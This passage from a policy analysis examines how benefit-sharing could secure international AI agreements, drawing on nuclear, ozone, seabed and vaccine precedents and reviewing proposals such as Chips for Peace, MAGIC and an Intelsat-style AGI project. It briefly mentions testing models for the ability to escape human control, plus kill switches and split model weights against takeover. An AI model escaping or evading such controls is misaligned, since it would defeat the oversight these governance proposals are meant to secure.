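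Early offers seem to have better prospects. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggests that the United States consider "buying out" an ally's sensitive nuclear programme with political, economic and military help. It expects this to work better with newcomers than with countries that have already built expensive facilities. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) compares policies from 1945 to 2012 and finds that lasting commitments to cooperate did most to make states scale back nuclear programmes, while coercion carried the greatest risk of making matters worse. Governments probably make lasting commitments more often to friendly states, which may also be easier to persuade.

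### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

A state can give up nuclear weapons and keep a complete nuclear power industry, but giving up frontier AI may mean losing a large part of a future industry. Companies sell the same general models that worry governments, so the recipient of an AI offer gives up income as well as military power, and the leader has to offer more.

Nuclear materials are also easier to control than AI model weights and training methods. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant to check whether any is missing. This kind of check can't detect the copying of weights or methods, because the originals stay where they were.

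The timing also differed because, as Stafford and Trager acknowledge, nuclear weapons already existed when states negotiated the treaty. Five states had tested them and would keep them, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to let the other be first. An agreement between the leading AI powers would have to settle who may go ahead, if anyone, while both could still win the race.

### Paying to protect the ozone layer

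The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage this layer and were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply. China and India still did not join. Both expected many more households to buy refrigerators, and their growing use of CFCs could have offset much of the reduction elsewhere.

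In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund. Richer countries pay into it, and it covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying. If converting a refrigerator factory costs $10 million and the new equipment will save $2 million in running costs, the incremental cost is $8 million, which the fund covers as a side payment.

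The parties set the first three-year budget at $160 million and allowed for another $80 million if more countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. By the mid-2020s, richer countries had paid in more than $4.5 billion. The parties agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, the largest so far. Every member state of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol.

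The treaty combined this money with trade limits. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and stop exporting to them starting in 1993. They also restricted trade in some products that contained the chemicals. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it followed the treaty's rules, so the limits penalized countries more for polluting than for staying outside the treaty.

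China and India joined the Montreal Protocol soon after it gained a fund for poorer countries, although its trade limits had been in the text since 1987, which suggests that the money mattered. But the limits were only beginning to take effect, and foreign companies were already developing substitutes, so nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed. The fund answered the objection that poorer countries should not have to pay for damage richer ones had caused, while the limits made it costly to build an export industry outside the protocol.

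The fund also dealt with some of the bargaining problems that an AI agreement would face. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee, and a decision put to a vote needs a majority of each group. The amended protocol states that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on the promised money and technology. A developing country that cannot comply because this help has not arrived can report the problem, and the parties may not begin proceedings against it while they consider the case. Donors therefore know that if they stop paying, recipients may stop complying.

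The committee also refused to pay for converting factories that used the old chemicals if their owners had installed the equipment after 25 July 1995. This cutoff removed the incentive to build a polluting factory in the hope of being paid to convert it, as a fixed baseline would in an AI agreement.

Cheating did occur. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the reports appeared and the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists detected these violations using air samples taken thousands of kilometres from the factories, which no inspector had visited, but secret AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

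The Montreal Protocol also required a much smaller sacrifice than an AI agreement might. Refrigerators still work without CFCs, but a country that is behind in AI and fears domination has no comparable substitute for frontier AI. No government feared that a rival would dominate it by keeping CFCs. American officials also estimated that, for the United States alone, protecting the ozone layer would be worth many times its cost, mainly because it would prevent skin cancer.

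### The seabed terms that rich states refused

In the 1970s, mining companies hoped to collect lumps of metal-rich rock from the deep ocean floor. Few countries had the technology. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declared the seabed beyond national limits the "common heritage of mankind" and created an international authority to license mining and share the proceeds.

The original terms were demanding. A company that wanted to mine had to survey two sites of similar value and leave one for the authority, which could reserve it for developing countries or mine it through its own company, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market, a licensed company had to supply it on fair commercial terms. Rich countries would help finance the Enterprise's first mine. The authority would limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.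 A later conference could change the system by a three-quarters vote, even if some members objected.

In return, mining companies would get secure rights to their sites. The convention also combined the sharing terms with matters the great powers cared about much more, such as the right of warships to pass through narrow straits. Negotiators hoped this would make the terms acceptable.

Navigation rights did not persuade the United States, Britain or West Germany to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the United States voted against it. President Reagan announced in 1983 that the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation and expected other countries to respect its rights under them. Those rights rested largely on long-standing custom, and few countries could have denied passage to the American navy. Rich states could therefore get these rights, their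 strongest reason to join, without joining.

By 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, nearly all from developing countries. Without the countries that could mine or fund it, the authority would have had little to share. In 1994 governments adopted an agreement that removed the production limits and the duties to transfer technology and finance the Enterprise. It also let groups of states with particular interests block decisions in the authority's council, and reserved a seat there for the largest economy, which would be the United States if it joined. Germany joined the convention that year, Japan and France in 1996, and Britain in 1997.

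The order of events is good evidence that the original terms had kept these countries out. Weak metal prices and the end of the Cold War also helped by making the dispute less important. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but its Senate has never approved the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed, so the world's largest economy may take the metals without sharing them under the convention.

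Supporters of early AI agreements hope that states will promise to share before they know who will win. When the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was adopted in 1982, nobody was making money from mining the deep seabed, but everyone knew which countries had the mining companies. States therefore no longer had the uncertainty that makes sharing attractive, and most countries in the AI race may no longer have it either.

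Poorer countries also had little to withhold. They could not mine the deep ocean, so they had no programme to give up, and the rich countries could do without their votes. A country without frontier AI is in a similar position unless it controls something the leading country needs, such as minerals, energy, a large market or part of the chip supply chain. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because seabed mining threatened no global catastrophe and so gave rich countries no safety reason to pay others to join.

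### Virus samples for vaccines

Laboratories need recent virus samples to prepare flu vaccines. For decades, countries sent theirs to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO) and asked for nothing in return. Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. It feared that its people would be unable to afford vaccines developed from its samples.

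Four years later, the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to promptly share flu viruses with pandemic potential, and companies that receive them from the network must sign contracts with the WHO. A vaccine maker chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its output during a pandemic, selling the WHO a similar share at an affordable price, or licensing its technology. Companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run when the framework began.

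The framework does not legally bind governments, but the contracts bind the companies that sign them. A company that refuses to sign can lose access to the samples. But it may be able to build a vaccine from a virus's published genetic sequence without a physical sample, and the framework left the treatment of such data unsettled. Open-weight models weaken an AI supplier's control in a similar way.

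The framework does much less to exclude countries. The WHO distributes vaccines according to risk and need, so a state that shares no samples can still receive some. That makes sense in a pandemic, since an outbreak anywhere can spread, but it means the framework relies more on mutual interest than on benefits reserved for members. Indonesia's refusal shows that a benefit can matter to a state that holds something others need, but not that the framework made other countries share more than they would have anyway.

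No flu pandemic occurred in the first 14 years of the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, so its contracts with companies went untested. Governments might stop companies from keeping their promises, as India showed in 2021 when it restricted exports of COVID-19 vaccines during a severe outbreak at home. Poorer countries that had relied on an Indian manufacturer then had to wait. An AI company's home government could likewise stop it from fulfilling a contract with a foreign government.

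The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, extends the idea beyond influenza. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of this and sell the rest at affordable prices. The governments left the detailed rules on access and benefit-sharing to an annex, which they planned to bring to the Assembly in May 2026. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

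Negotiators postponed the part they disagreed on most. Developing countries wanted binding contracts and some benefits between pandemics. Countries with large drug industries wanted fast access to samples and data, without terms that might discourage research. The United States, home to several of the most important manufacturers, left the negotiations in January 2025. A sharing system can still include American companies through contracts, but only if those companies need its samples or choose to take part.

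A country that shares a virus sample gives up little and loses no power. The closest equivalent in AI would be an agreement under which countries report dangerous model behaviour or cyberattacks and receive defensive tools in return. A government that accepts such an agreement may still refuse to limit its own models.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The most successful bargains gave each side something to lose. China and India could have undone much of the Montreal Protocol's work, and several states without nuclear weapons could have built them. Indonesia had viruses that vaccine makers needed. The developing countries that wrote the seabed rules had a majority of the votes, but they could not make rich countries join. An AI leader is likely to offer the most to states that could build dangerous systems or disrupt the supply of chips, and the poorest countries may get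 little from a purely strategic bargain.

Benefits gave countries more reason to join a treaty when outsiders couldn't get them. Access to nuclear technology became a stronger reason to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty once suppliers refused to sell to countries outside it. Free passage at sea gave the United States no reason to join the Law of the Sea Convention because it already had free passage. A single supplier can rarely exclude anyone for long. The nuclear rules depended on the main exporters acting together, and they weakened when the exporters made an exception for India. For AI, the United States and China would probably both have to withhold the benefits from countries that don't join.

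Benefit-sharing also worked better when the benefit could be separated from the danger. CFC substitutes did the same job as CFCs without damaging the ozone layer, and a power reactor that needs imported fuel is a poor way to build a bomb in secret. Where benefit and danger were hard to separate, as with uranium enrichment, sharing increased the danger.

Payments lasted longest where they generated the political support needed to continue them. Donors to the Multilateral Fund paid modest sums for something they wanted, and could see the results before agreeing to the next three-year budget. The seabed convention called for companies to commit technology in advance to a competitor, for profits that nobody had yet made. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI bodies, warns that analogies with organisations founded decades ago often understate how much world politics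 has changed. The United States, for instance, now uses non-binding agreements more than treaties, which would make it harder to secure a promise to pay for decades.

None of the four agreements persuaded a great power to give up a technology it expected to be decisive for its security while a rival kept developing it. The nuclear treaty came closest, but it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. Israel, India and Pakistan, which all faced hostile neighbours, never joined, and North Korea left. Civilian benefits worked best on states that already had limited reasons to want the bomb or had an ally to protect them.

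## Proposals for AI agreements

Many proposals for international AI agreements since 2023 include some sharing of benefits, but they differ in which countries would receive them. A state without a frontier AI programme would usually promise never to start one, to regulate the companies and data centres on its soil, or to help control the supply of chips. It would give up little today by making these promises. A rival with frontier models would have to limit work that it already depends on and expects to matter for its security. No great power accepted such a limit under the nuclear, ozone, seabed or flu agreements. An offer that persuades Kenya or Brazil may therefore not persuade China.

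### Coalitions led by the United States

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an alliance whose members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping dangerous AI and the chips needed to build it from non-members. The states that gain most from AI would pay for the sharing, which would mainly benefit members in poorer regions. Recipients could choose among cheaper access to released models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing power for running them, training, and cash.

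A central organisation would write the safety standards, and each member would turn them into national law. Inspectors from the organisation and from other members would check compliance. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. In 2024 this was a serious threat, because the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of advanced AI chips.

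The threat works less well against a country that makes its own chips. O'Keefe concedes that if China builds an independent chip industry, the alliance would be seriously weakened unless it let China in. A member might also take shared chips and model weights and then leave, which is another reason to offer hosted models instead. The plan also assumes that private companies do most frontier development, since a government that built its own AI for military reasons would have to police itself.

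O'Keefe does not specify what the safety standards would require. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, has since suggested rules for the United States that could serve as those standards. Outside testers would check whether large models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. An alliance could ask its members to adopt the same rules, but only once the United States had accepted them.

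Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had described a more confrontational coalition in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure their chip supply, expand their AI quickly and delay their adversaries' access to chips. They would use military superiority as a threat and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in exchange for supporting the coalition's efforts to promote democracy, until its isolated adversaries were better off giving up the competition too.

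This strategy includes an offer to a rival, but only after the coalition has won a clear advantage. By then the coalition has little need to be generous, and a rival that foresees this has a strong reason to race before the coalition gains that advantage. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark objects that the strategy is against American security interests whatever one's politics, because in a race between the United States and China "the only winners will be machines". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a later version, in which democracies share supply chains with each other, deny adversaries access and tighten export controls on chips. The main purpose of sharing in that version is to hold the alliance together.

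### Paying to protect a lead

*Sharing the AI Windfall* gives two uses for strategic benefit-sharing. One is to build a safety coalition like the one O'Keefe describes. The other is to secure the American lead, so that the leading project can slow down for testing and safety research without a rival close behind.

Protecting the United States' lead in AI would take separate deals with allies and competitors. States that matter to the chip supply, such as Taiwan, would get money and more American protection. In return, they would guarantee supplies to the United States and enforce stronger sanctions and export controls against its competitors. A competitor might get narrow AI models useful mainly for defence if it credibly promised to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal model weights.

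The deal with allies is plausible, since each side has something the other needs. The competitor, however, seems to get little for conceding the race. Stafford and Trager's laggard also concedes, but it gets a steady flow of the leader's general technology in return. The plan also doesn't require the leader to use its lead for safety. Justen acknowledges that the American project might instead build new models faster than it could make them safe. A competitor could reasonably ask the leader for a commitment in return, such as outside testing before each larger training run.

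The offer might also start the race it is meant to prevent. Justen warns that the size of the benefits and of the commitments requested in return could signal that the United States sees AI as the key technology of the future. A government that had treated AI as one industry among many might then conclude that it should spend far more on it.

Roussel and colleagues' formula shows how this could outweigh the sharing itself. Suppose two equal states are pausing together, and one of them puts the winner's advantage at 0.6 and the harm from lost control at 0.7. It keeps the pause because its threshold is 0.55. An offer that lowered the winner's advantage by 0.2 should make the pause safer by lowering the threshold to 0.04. But if the offer also convinces this state that the winner's advantage was 0.9 before sharing, sharing lowers it only to 0.7. The threshold then rises to 0.81, and the state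 does better by racing.

Justen replies that careful policy design and diplomacy can probably manage such risks, and that they are a reason to be vigilant rather than to drop the idea. This is rather general, and a better answer in late 2026 is that the signal reveals little. Washington has already cut foreigners off from two frontier models by public order, and every major government already knows that AI matters. Asking a rival to abandon a specific research method could still reveal which method the leader fears, but asking it to limit the size of training runs would reveal less.

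### Building AGI together

A joint project is meant to end the race by making the competitors co-owners. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a highly secure institution that alone may train the most advanced models. Signatories would ban training runs above 10^24 operations outside it and require cloud companies to block them. The consortium would stop building whenever it could not show that its models were safe. Members would share the results, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments and later including the profits from automated work. Countries that refused to sign or broke the rules would lose access to AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

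MAGIC could in principle bind a rival, because the United States and China would accept the same ban and could both own what MAGIC develops. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the two countries championing the treaty together, and mention Singapore as a possible site because it has strong relations with both. They leave aside whether any of this is politically feasible.

The terms suit the laggard better than the leader. In the earlier race in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader is ahead by 0.1 and both states put the harm from lost control at 2, racing is worth 0.32 to the leader. A perfectly safe joint project that split the prize equally between the two states would be worth 0.5 to each, so the leader should prefer it to racing. But a mutual pause in which the leader kept its lead and the winner gave the loser 0.15 was worth 0.66 to the leader, so it would prefer the pause to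 the joint project. If ten signatories split the prize equally, each would get 0.1, and the leader would rather race.

Hausenloy and colleagues offer a partial answer, since all ten members could make full use of a new medicine, but the members would still have to divide the profits and control over the technology.

Secrecy makes equal treatment harder. MAGIC would let many states join the ban but admit few to its most sensitive research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly suggests that a joint AI body may have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, or require its members to join a governance regime first. A rival excluded from the research would have to trust those conducting it, even though it was racing because it lacked that trust.

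In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar look for a joint project that the United States might accept. Intelsat was the organisation through which the United States and its allies built a global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. Members invested capital and paid for their use of the system. In return they got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to inventions and technical data, and a share of the contracts if their companies' bids were competitive. The United States started with about 60% of the votes, and the rules kept its share above 50%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States needed some allied support for them.

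The arrangement was set up quickly. Congress passed the founding law in August 1962, the first members signed two years later, and the network covered the globe by 1969. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get.

The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat and set up its own network in 1971, which stayed small. Armed forces kept separate satellites, so joining Intelsat did not require any state to give up military capability. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leader can attract allies and poorer countries by sharing a commercial technology, but no evidence that the same terms would attract a rival.

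The United States also promised at the start to renegotiate, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40%. All sides had expected its technical lead to shrink, so it was trading away influence it would probably lose anyway. But an AI leader that expected its lead to grow would be promising to give up control when it no longer needed anyone's consent. Forethought leaves open whether members could enforce their commitments against a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

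### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the satellite model into a draft treaty. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other governments, including China's, and very large companies could buy shares later. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and the right to buy the best chips, and governments would also get votes. In return, they would need the project's approval to use more than 10^27 operations to train any model.

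Countries that did not join, but verifiably stayed below the same limit and did not attack members, would get paid access to the project's released models, trade in AI products, a small share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with non-members that broke these conditions. This is a good deal for a country without a frontier programme, because it might never have exceeded the limit anyway.

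The draft is a poor deal for China. It reserves 10% of the shares for countries that comply with the conditions, with half of that divided equally and half by population. China would get about 0.9% of the shares, worth 0.009 if the whole prize is worth 1. In the race described above, a laggard can expect to get 0.34 by racing against a careful leader, and 0.10 even if the leader is three times as far ahead.

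Buying more shares would give China money but little protection. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15%. Together they would have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions such as when to deploy a model, so if they agreed, they could make those decisions even if every other country objected.

The other founders get much stronger safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to unlock them. Forethought intends these measures to protect against an American takeover. It also lists threats that allies could make to obtain such terms, including refusing to supply chip-making machines. The main bargain is therefore between the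 United States and the countries whose factories it needs. Bostrom's plan for wide ownership of private AI companies would give foreign investors a similar financial stake but less control.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a looser version, an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Users in participating countries could use its frontier model through a central service. Alternatively, the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each country, and inspectors would watch for copying and dangerous retraining, much as nuclear inspectors check plants for missing fuel. Local licensing would better protect allies from a sudden American cut-off, but it would increase the risk of theft.

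### Limits with incentives attached

Other proposals restrict AI development everywhere and add benefits to make the restrictions acceptable. The size of the benefits needed depends on where the restrictions begin. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compare proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Controls that began at 10^21 would affect universities and small companies in many countries, and their governments might all want compensation. Forethought's draft sets its limit a million times higher, at 10^27, which for now would require almost nothing of a state without a frontier programme.

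Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), sets the lowest threshold. Under Article VII, each party promises to work in good faith on measures to distribute the potential benefits of safe AI globally. The article does not specify who would pay, how much or by when. Because the benefits are meant for the whole world, a state would not have to sign to receive them. Article IV of the nuclear treaty is equally vague, and it became a strong incentive only once suppliers refused states outside the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers more to a rival by giving China the founding council seat described earlier.

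Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop a project only when there was evidence of danger. Government AI safety institutes would examine models above a threshold during training. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to pause development. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian AI, and it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

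A state needs smaller benefits to accept a conditional limit than a fixed one. Suppose a state values its programme at 30 and sees a 20% chance that auditors will ever stop it. Its expected loss from signing is then 6, so benefits worth 7 could persuade it to sign. But if the auditors do order a pause, the state stands to lose 30, and benefits worth 7 will not keep it in the treaty. The benefits would have to increase when a pause began, or other members would have to pause too.

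Scholefield and colleagues review joint research, shared technology and trade as incentives for joining such a treaty. They consider the last two the most promising but include neither in the provisions they list for their own treaty, so a government could not tell from the proposal what it would receive or from whom.

As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues, would have an international organisation certify states that enforce common safety standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Certified states would therefore provide the benefit of joining, which is access to their markets.

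The strength of this incentive depends on who joins. If both the United States and China required certificates, a country without one would have few places left to buy or sell advanced AI. If only one of them did, the other could still trade with countries outside the scheme. Certification also gives military programmes little reason to comply, because they sell nothing, and these programmes are probably what worries a rival most.

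### Frameworks for sharing with poorer countries

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance group, starts from the needs of countries that may otherwise miss out on AI. The framework has three parts: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. AI leaders would provide money, technology and training, and in return recipients would accept controls on the most dangerous uses. The framework also sets out what recipient countries need in place before they can benefit.

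Other proposals would add similar terms to existing diplomacy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* suggested benefit-sharing arrangements for India's AI Impact Summit. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for controlled flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, citing the World Trade Organization's technology-transfer rules as a precedent.

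These plans describe the recipients' side in more detail than most coalition proposals do, but a self-interested leader may see little reason to fund them because most recipients have no frontier programme to give up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points to biodiversity agreements, in which poorer countries can be said to receive benefits in exchange for their genetic resources or for safety measures. For a similar agreement on AI, recipients would need to control something that leaders want just as much.

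Scholefield and colleagues review several proposals that begin with a framework convention, a broad treaty that leaves details to later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas recommend adding market access and shared benefits to attract members. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, covering both benefits and risks. Starting with a broad treaty makes it easy to get governments to sign, but unless the treaty links the protocols, a government could sign the one on benefits and skip the one on safety.

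### Which proposals could bind a rival

China already has close substitutes for most of what these proposals offer. It lacks assurance that the United States will not gain a decisive strategic advantage, and neither model access nor aid can provide that assurance.

MAGIC, the conditional treaty and the global compute cap come closest to providing it, because they would restrict the United States as well. Each rival would mainly gain the other's restraint, but benefit-sharing could still help by making second place less damaging or by compensating the state that gave up more. All three depend on inspections good enough to catch a secret programme, and under MAGIC the rivals would also have to trust a shared laboratory. China might accept Forethought's terms if it fell much further behind, or if its leaders came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

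Chips for Peace and the Oxford framework fit states without frontier programmes much better than states with them. Agreements with states that lack these programmes would still be useful, because they could close off places where a developer might escape regulation, secure the chip supply and prevent new competitors from appearing. But an alliance that excludes China may push it to build its own chips faster, which would weaken the alliance's main threat, to withhold chips.

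The two kinds of bargain could work in sequence. The United States and China could first agree on a limit, then jointly reserve benefits for countries that accepted it. Starting with smaller countries instead is easier diplomatically, and may be the only option while the United States and China disagree about the danger.

| Proposal | Who gives what to whom | Commitment in return | Enforcement | Weakest point | Whom it could bind |
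|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | AI leaders give model access, computing power, training and cash to members, especially poorer ones | Regulate frontier AI and keep it from outsiders | Inspections, expulsion and loss of chips | China may make its own chips | States that import chips |
| Amodei's coalition of democracies | Democracies give AI's benefits to a growing circle of supporters | Support the coalition; adversaries stop competing | Military superiority and isolation | A rival has reason to race before the offer arrives | Allies and undecided states |
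| Securing the American lead | The United States gives protection and money to allies, and defensive AI to competitors | Allies control chips; competitors stop some development | Export controls and loss of benefits | Nothing obliges the leader to use its lead for safety | Allies, and perhaps a distant competitor |
| MAGIC | A joint institution gives discoveries and profits to all signatories | No advanced training elsewhere | Cloud monitoring and chip controls | The leader gives up its lead | Rivals, if they trust the institution |
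| Intelsat for AGI | A joint project gives profits, votes and chips to members, and smaller benefits to outsiders that comply | No very large training runs without approval | Loss of AI-related trade | The founders can outvote everyone else | Allies and states without frontier programmes |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Not specified | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Safety institutes, chip tracking and inspections | A pause costs most just when auditors order it | Rivals, if inspections work |
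| Certification with trade limits | Certified states give each other access to their markets | Enforce common safety standards | Loss of trade in AI products | Fails if a major AI power trades with outsiders | States that need foreign AI markets |
| Global compute cap | All parties promise to spread benefits worldwide | Accept controls on large training runs | International monitoring | Outsiders could receive the benefits too | Rivals, if the cap is verifiable |
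| Oxford framework | AI leaders give money, technology and skills to poorer countries | Help stop dangerous capabilities from spreading | Depends on the agreement that adopts it | Leaders have little selfish reason to pay | States without frontier programmes |

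## What governments offer each other now

Governments have not adopted any of these plans, but they already make their own deals over AI. China offers training and a seat in a new international organisation. The United States offers chips, financing and investment in return for purchases, tighter security or political support. Almost none of these arrangements requires the recipient to limit its own AI development.

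| Arrangement | What is on offer | What the recipient gives | Does it bind? | Main return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A seat in a new body | Support for its aims | A treaty, with no announced limits on AI | Political support |
| US tiered chip rule, 2025 | Larger chip quotas | Export controls and security that match American ones | It would have, but lasted four months | Security of chips |
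| US chip deals in the Gulf | Tens of thousands of chips | Security, reporting and investment | Through export licences | Investment and alignment |
| American AI exports programme | Complete AI systems with financing | Payment for American products | Through commercial contracts | Market share |
| Pax Silica | Investment and business partnerships | Protection of technology and supply chains | No | Political alignment |
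| US-China AI talks | Warnings and crisis contacts | The same | No | Limited safety steps |
| Proposed UN fund for AI | Computing power, data and skills | Nothing | No | None for the donor |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Not yet specified | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Not yet negotiated | Safety commitments |

### What China offers, and what it could withhold

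On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in the city. Twelve of the founders are in Asia and ten are in Africa, and the rest include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

The published terms are general. According to the summary in China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the organisation will follow the purposes of the United Nations Charter, promote international cooperation, and help AI develop in a beneficial, safe and equitable direction. The summary mentions no inspections, no limits on members' AI work and no benefits reserved for members. Signing seems to require little of a government beyond public support for a body that China founded and hosts.

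President Xi Jinping announced more concrete benefits at a conference in Shanghai that opened the next day. China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and let 30 countries use MAZU, its AI system for weather warnings, according to Beijing Review's *Fair access and shared benefits* (2026). If China spread the places evenly over about 130 developing countries, each would get around eight a year. Xi made the offer to developing countries in general, and the magazine reports no conditions, so China is sharing benefits without a bargain, although it may gain goodwill, influence over future rules and customers for its companies. Weather warnings save lives, and sharing them is about as safe as sharing AI can be because they don't help anyone train a frontier model.

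In October China also moved towards being able to withhold AI, when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Already published technology would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

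China could one day license restricted models only to states that accept agreed safety rules, though the draft controls do not include such an offer. For now, the lenient treatment of open-source models makes ordinary models too easy to get for access to them to work as a members-only benefit.

### American chips and their conditions

The most systematic American attempt to trade AI for security commitments was a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that lasted four months. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and about 20 other states could not buy them at all. Each of the remaining 120 or so countries could import about 50,000 advanced chips between 2025 and 2027. A government could double this quota by signing an agreement with Washington that aligned its export controls and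 technology security with American policy.

The extra 50,000 chips were available only to governments that signed up to published conditions. Those conditions had more to do with keeping technology away from China than with how carefully the recipient developed its own models, but secure data centres and controlled chips would also have helped a later safety agreement. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed. The administration said the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

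Individual deals replaced the common terms. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. The Emirati government had also promised to invest in American data centres and align its national security rules with those of the United States.

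Buyers have some reason to keep to these conditions, because the department can refuse the next licence if they break them. But a government negotiating its own deal cannot know what terms the next government will get, so it has a reason to hold out for better ones. Under the withdrawn rule, every country in the middle group could see that they were all offered the same terms.

The United States has also allowed chip sales to its main rival without asking for restraint in return. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which was less advanced than the company's best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Washington then tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).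 The United States could in principle offer chips in exchange for a safety commitment from China, but the offer would achieve little if Washington expanded access to raise revenue and restricted it before a summit, because China could not plan around such a supply.

The American AI exports programme, which Trump created in July 2025, is meant to spread American technology and reduce other countries' reliance on systems from rival states. Groups of companies put together packages of chips, data centres, models, software and security, and government agencies can help foreign buyers finance them. In return, buyers mainly give their business. Their purchases might still help a later agreement, since a supplier that maintains a country's AI systems could withhold that maintenance, but the programme doesn't require any promises about developing dangerous models.

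### Pax Silica and its three lists of signatories

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. News reports give very different figures for its size because governments have signed three separate documents.

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the original declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 are the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to the State Department announcement cited in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

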